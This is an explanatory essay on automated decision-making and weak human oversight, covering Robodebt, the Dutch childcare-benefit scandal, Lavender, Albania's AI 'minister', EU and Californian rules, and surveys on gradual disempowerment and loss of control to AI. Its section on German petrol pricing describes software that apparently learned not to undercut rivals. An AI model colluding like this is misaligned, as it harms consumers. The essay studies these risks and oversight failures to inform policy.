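In Australia, a person's welfare benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Robodebt took a person's annual income from the tax office and divided it evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose a student has no job for 13 fortnights and claims 500 dollars in each, then works for 13 fortnights at 1,000 dollars and claims nothing. Averaging makes it look as if she earned 500 dollars every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100, she appears to have been overpaid by 200 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and she would get a demand for 2,600 dollars she didn't owe.

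She then had to prove the calculation wrong, perhaps with payslips from years earlier, since the scheme went back to 2010. Officials had previously done more of that checking. Shifting it to recipients let the government issue wrong debts with little effort and made them hard to dispute.

Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry. Its report traces the scheme from a pilot in April 2015 to November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

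The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes how officials set aside doubts about the scheme's legality before it began. Heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 did not stop it for another three years. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, by Community Legal Centres Australia, points out that many tribunal decisions also rejected income averaging. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not routinely publish these decisions, so the department could cancel the debts of people who won and keep sending the same letter to everyone else.

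A test case in the Federal Court and a class action ended the Robodebt scheme. The government cancelled the debts in 2020, and Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Morrison had proposed the scheme as a minister. It was supposed to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, but the royal commission calculated a net cost of about 565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

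The commission's report, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, calls "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. That is fair, but people also chose the rule and defended it. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) connects the scheme to a political culture that valued a minister who acted as a "welfare cop". Robodebt is therefore a clearer example of an institution pursuing a bad proxy, money recovered, than of a machine taking control. The machine mattered because it let the department pursue that proxy on a scale caseworkers could not have managed.

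### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official was not told why an application had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the country's data-protection authority ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

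This system had a human reviewer, but she was in a poor position to disagree with it. An official who doesn't know why a computer marked a file as suspicious will probably keep looking for something wrong until she finds it.

Her findings could ruin a family because the authority interpreted the law as all or nothing. Parents who had received 10,000 euros but could not show that they had paid their own contribution of a few hundred could have to repay the full amount. People wrote and enforced this rule, so officials using a perfectly accurate model would still have imposed absurd penalties, though only on families who had made real mistakes.

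The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019, even though the national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and two persistent members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, did much to expose the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had done the parents an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation, but it cannot easily restore the homes and marriages that some of them lost.

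In both countries, the institutions that corrected the error still relied on people who could read a file and be shocked by it. This gives some support to the objection that societies fix problems as they emerge, but the reliance on people is also why Kulveit and colleagues worry about courts, ministries and the press automating at the same time. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, raise the related danger that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders bypass human checks. Some of Robodebt's compliance staff warned their managers about the scheme. Their warnings did not stop it, but their emails later helped the commission establish what had happened.

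### Prices that rise without an agreement

German petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities, which publish the data almost immediately. Stephanie Assad and colleagues used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often, in smaller steps and sooner after a rival's change.

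In the first version of their study, released in 2020, stations with competitors nearby raised their profit margins by about 9% after apparently adopting the software, while stations with no local competitor did not. Where two stations shared a market, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did. This suggests weaker competition rather than better forecasts of demand, since better forecasts would also help a lone station. The rise took about a year to begin, which would fit programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other. The main weakness is that the researchers inferred which stations used the software, and a station might have changed its pricing for another reason at the same time.

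No official ordered these stations to reverse the change, and it is unclear what law they would have broken. Competition law mostly forbids agreements. In 2015, the American poster seller David Topkins pleaded guilty to using software to fix prices on Amazon, but he and his competitors had first agreed to do so. When two programs each respond sensibly to the other's prices, there is no such agreement.

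Authorities have had more success where rivals shared information. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords gave its software confidential data about their rents and received recommendations based on one another's data. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to limits on its use of such data, including a requirement that it be at least a year old. In August 2025, a US appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had used the same pricing software as one another. The plaintiffs in that case did not claim that the hotels had pooled confidential data. Of the cases here, pricing comes closest to many systems together moving in a bad direction. The harm is also harder to expose, because drivers who overpay by a few cents have no mistaken letter to show a journalist.

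### Dismissed by an app and targeted by a list

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found instead that the staff's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic, and that Uber had not shown otherwise. The courts' disagreement suggests how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a person made a decision.

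In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the list was wrong about one time in ten. At that speed and error rate, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of them would be mistakes.

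The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they don't have the list or the review records. Militaries have reasons to keep both secret, but secrecy also prevents the scrutiny by journalists, lawyers and auditors that corrected the errors in the Dutch and Australian schemes.

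In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the battery's software classified the jet as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The US Defense Science Board later reported that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The crew had formal authority over the launch, but little real control over it because of their training and the short time they had to decide.

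### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI "minister" named Diella. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100% free of corruption". If Diella had done this work, it would have been the most extreme delegation of government power to AI so far.

The official decree did not list Diella among the ministers. It made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), and Albania's constitution requires ministers to be human. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reported that Rama also said he was not delegating final decisions. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) noted that Diella won an award for government innovation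 at a summit in Dubai in February 2026, though it was technically still a chatbot.

A year after the announcement, the head of the public procurement agency said the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Rama has announced a second system, Gjoni, for procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported him as saying that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, contrary to the original idea.

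Diella has a title but, so far, no formal or real authority. Its only demonstrated work is helping citizens use a government website. A video message in Diella's name claimed more than 3 million interactions and help with 160,000 official documents, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

People still control the system, but that does not make it trustworthy. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders, though those tenders did not include Diella's development. If such an agency ran an AI system that awarded contracts, a corrupt official could adjust the system instead of bribing a committee.

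*AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) reports that Albania also uses AI to help translate its laws and align them with those of the European Union. This may matter more than the avatar, because a mistranslated clause could bind people for years, and the lawyers who check thousands of pages have the same reasons to skim as anyone else who supervises AI.

In June 2025, ProPublica reported that a programmer from the Department of Government Efficiency had used a language model to pick out contracts for the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs to cancel. The model read only the beginning of each contract. It listed about 1,100 of them as worth $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. The programmer said that nobody should simply run his code and do what it recommended. Veterans Affairs said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, and it had cancelled only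 a fraction of the 2,000 or more contracts on the model's list. The review did filter the list, but it is unclear whether the staff chose well.

### The aged-care tool without an override

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool is a less famous but better example of real delegation. Since 1 November 2025, this software has determined how much home care the government will fund for an older person. An assessor visits, asks questions and enters the answers. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the software applies fixed rules and the assessor cannot override the result.

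Internal notes in *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, state that human delegates decide the level of care but must follow prescribed rules and use the information recorded in the tool. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that independent senator David Pocock asked at a Senate inquiry what the assessors were for in that case, and was told they were there to run the tool.

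The government removed the override only two years after the royal commission told it to give people a clear path to review and let experts inspect its algorithms. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. There is a reasonable argument for removing the override, because when assessors can overrule the tool, two people with the same needs may get different help if one has a more generous assessor. But according to the Aged Care Guide, the department never tried out the tool before introducing it, so it did not know how often the rules would produce a result that any assessor would reject.

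The reaction was faster this time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026, and the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). By July, the Senate had passed a bill, against the government's wishes, to restore the override, and the minister had promised some form of human oversight, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). That promise took about eight months, whereas Robodebt continued for three years after the criticism became intense. The memory of Robodebt probably helped, since a member of the government's advisory panel compared the two.

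### What the law requires of a human overseer

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an organisation can add a person who approves everything. Courts have narrowed this loophole. The Amsterdam judges looked at what Uber's reviewers actually did, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

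Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system and stay alert to automation bias. The article does not require a person to approve every decision. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. Requiring a stop button does not keep overseers interested through a thousand cases a week.

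These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. There will therefore be no evidence before 2028 on whether Article 14 works. The Act also excludes military systems, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act probably would not have covered Robodebt.

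From July 2027, California's No Robo Bosses Act, signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system for dismissal or discipline decisions, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use a result that this person cannot corroborate or finds misleading. The law does not define "primarily". National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotion and contractors.

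The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the data that the system used or with other evidence, such as witness interviews. Which evidence the reviewer uses could determine whether the law has any effect. An official who checked a Robodebt letter against the tax office's annual figure would have found the arithmetic correct every time, and would have seen the error only by looking at a payslip.

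Many employers will have to make that choice. In an OECD survey cited by ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool that automates part of management. That figure includes tools used for much milder purposes than dismissal, so the number of firings the law will affect is unknown.

### Does a required reviewer change anything?

In a study published in 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can make a bad system look legitimate. A Polish system for unemployed people supports his conclusion. From 2014, software sorted them into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job-centre clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than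 one case in a hundred. The low rate could also mean that the software was usually right, but the clerks had little time for each person. Poland abandoned the system in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against it.

Other reviewers have done much better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about possible child neglect see a risk score before they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment and found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk assessment. Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the assessment did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, but that following it automatically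 would have made them worse.

The Allegheny workers had information that wasn't in the software because they had heard the caller describe the child, while the Polish clerks had little beyond the answers they had typed into the software. This difference may matter more than whether the law calls the person an overseer, but two cases from different countries and kinds of work cannot establish that.

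People who appeal also bring new information, and reviews of the Australian aged-care decisions suggest that this helps. According to the Aged Care Guide, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those they ruled on. Another 215 applicants withdrew, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59% rate is a poor measure of the tool's overall accuracy, because people with good reason to complain are the most likely to ask for a review. But it does show that human review can change outcomes when the reviewer has the power to do so and someone explains what went wrong.

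However, an appeal helps only the person who makes it. If a tool wrongly decides 100 cases, ten people appeal and six win, 94 errors remain. A frail 85-year-old may not appeal because she doesn't know she could have received more. To correct the rest, the agency would have to search for similar cases whenever someone won. The Robodebt commission came close to recommending this when it asked officials to identify tribunal rulings with wider consequences. It would also help to have reviewers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answer. This would show how often a careful person disagrees with the machine, including in cases where nobody complained.

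## Surveys of experts, companies, workers and the public

Checking a random sample of a machine's decisions costs money, and an agency or company will probably pay for it only if its leaders believe that handing over decisions is risky. Surveys show how seriously various groups take that risk and which decisions workers and voters say they would give up.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between, so they can change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided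 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. In later rounds they could also see the reasons for others' ratings before revising their own.

One of the risks, "loss of human agency and autonomy", is close to gradual disempowerment. It covers cases where people delegate key decisions to AI, or AI makes decisions that reduce their control, until they feel disempowered, cannot shape their own lives or lose mental abilities. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in this risk, and only two other risks had more.

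Loss of human agency did not rank among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. The experts gave it a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five other risks, including power centralisation and unemployment, stayed above 10%.

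This lower ranking is only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may more easily picture catastrophic harm from an attack than from slow social change. The hypothesis also spans several categories, with lost jobs counted under "inequality and unemployment", a race between AI developers under "competitive dynamics", and trouble among interacting AI agents under "multi-agent risks". Still, the experts rated power centralisation, in which a few people or companies gain control, as more severe than people losing control to AI.

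The experts' comments show that they had different harms in mind. One expected people to neglect the loss of human agency until 2030, though the years before then might be their last chance to prevent the worst outcomes. Another put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with mitigation, reasoning that cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. A third was thinking of suicides among people who depend on AI for emotional support.

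The percentages are informed judgements, not measured frequencies. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a worldwide loss of democracy, or financial losses above 100 billion dollars, which is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. The study reports averages, which a few very worried experts can raise greatly. If nine experts say 2% and one says 80%, the average is 9.8%, which none of them believes. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Repeating the questions can clear up misunderstandings but cannot correct for this.

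### Who should act, and what companies acknowledge

The experts also rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk. For nearly all 24 risks, they gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable but much less responsible. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, compares this to aviation, where the public suffers from accidents but manufacturers and regulators have to prevent them. But aviation has binding standards and liability rules, which AI mostly lacks.

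Experts disagreed somewhat about who is most responsible for loss of human agency. One gave developers of general-purpose AI the highest rating because their designs determine how much autonomy people can keep. Another held users primarily responsible because they choose what to delegate. More evidence would not fully settle this, because it is partly a dispute about whom to blame when each user makes a sensible choice and the combined result is bad.

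Companies that use AI also got a high average rating for this risk, 4.2 out of 5, but few mention it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. A language model searched for passages that acknowledged any of the same 24 risks, and a person then checked the result for each company. The table compares the findings with the experts' estimates.

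| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with cost-effective mitigation | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 35% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 4% |
| Power centralisation | 11% | 0% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 3% |
| AI misalignment | 9% | 2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 7% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency | 5–10% | 4% |
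| Discrimination | 5–10% | 41% |

The four companies that acknowledged loss of human agency were all in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and media. None of the 100 smaller companies acknowledged it. Saeri and colleagues therefore estimate that 0.4% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledge this risk, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 3.1%. Among the top 100 companies, only a tenth of those in sectors that the experts considered extremely vulnerable to the risk acknowledged it.

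A company may be addressing a risk that it does not report. For example, a bank could require a manager to decide every large loan without describing the loss of human control as a risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. The sample also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed. The researchers collected the documents in early 2026, so some companies may have said more since.

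The pattern is still informative, because companies tend to report risks that could cost them money. A company whose hiring software discriminates may be sued, but one whose managers gradually stop making decisions may only see its costs fall. As in the layoff trap, much of the harm would fall on others. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks, and on others specific to their sector and role. They note that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after reporting became compulsory. But there is no agreed unit, like tonnes for emissions, for how much decision-making a company has handed over.

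### Different dates for much the same event

Experts' predictions of when machines will be able to do all human work depend heavily on how researchers word the question. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences (Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The group asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when this would be true of every occupation.

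| What machines can do better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance, according to the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Experts who were asked when machines will be able to do every occupation put the date 69 years later than experts who were asked about every task. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of experts is unlikely to explain the gap.

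Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents answered differently about tasks and occupations. Before asking about all occupations, they asked about particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded people of everything a job involves. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that scientific progress would continue without major disruption. People may also picture a task as something a machine can complete in isolation, but an occupation as including responsibility for decisions and relationships with colleagues.

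Wording also affected their answers about losing control. Respondents gave a median 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A different group, asked for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, gave 10%. The second possibility is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. These forecasts can show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they are too sensitive to wording to show whether the chance is nearer 5% or 10%.

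*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives newer estimates of when AGI will exist. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, experts gave a median date of 2050, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047.

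A headline that gave 2050 as the experts' date for AGI would make them sound more confident than they are, because their estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it did, would give it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 overall.

AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, so none of these dates is a forecast of when people will hand over control. Society might keep human judges long after machines could do the job, and institutions can hand over decisions long before machines are good at making them, as Australia did with Robodebt.

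### What workers want to keep

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University asked 1,500 American workers how much they wanted AI to automate tasks in their own jobs. The resulting database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers favoured automation for 46% of the tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. They were much less willing to give up creative work. Many of those who had concerns did not trust AI to be accurate.

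The researchers also asked how much human involvement workers wanted, on a five-level scale from no involvement to complete dependence on a person. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common preference in 45% of occupations. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

These answers weaken the idea that people will resist automation in general, but they also suggest that many workers would object to losing control of their work. Employers usually decide what to automate, so these objections will influence those decisions only while employers still need the workers.

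The survey also asked about tasks one at a time and did not ask whether people would accept the handover that results from delegating many of them. An accountant might gladly let AI schedule her meetings, enter her data and draft her reports, but object if her employer then decided that it no longer needed an accountant.

What people say they want may also differ from what they use AI for. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use in Anthropic's early usage records. Some of these occupations may employ few people, or AI may not yet have been able to do the work. The workers answered in early 2025, before many of them had used an AI agent, and their experience since then may have made them want automation more or less.

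### Whether the public would let AI govern

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. About six in ten said AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, but about seven in ten said it should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits.

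Opinion differs between countries. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would replace some members of parliament with an algorithm that had access to their data. Support was 51% among Europeans overall, 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of people in Britain were opposed. The question was hypothetical, so some respondents may have been expressing dissatisfaction with politicians rather than trust in algorithms.

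People seem to object most to AI making the final decision. In a Pew survey from December 2022, 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, while 41% opposed using it to review applications. But an AI system that draws up the shortlist already makes much of the hiring decision.

The same problem affects the answers about benefits. Searching for fraud, which sounds like a limited, technical job, was roughly what the Dutch childcare-benefit model did. Supporters of such a system may expect the official to judge each case independently. A pollster could test this by asking whether they would still support it if officials had only a few minutes for each file and no explanation of why the computer had flagged it.
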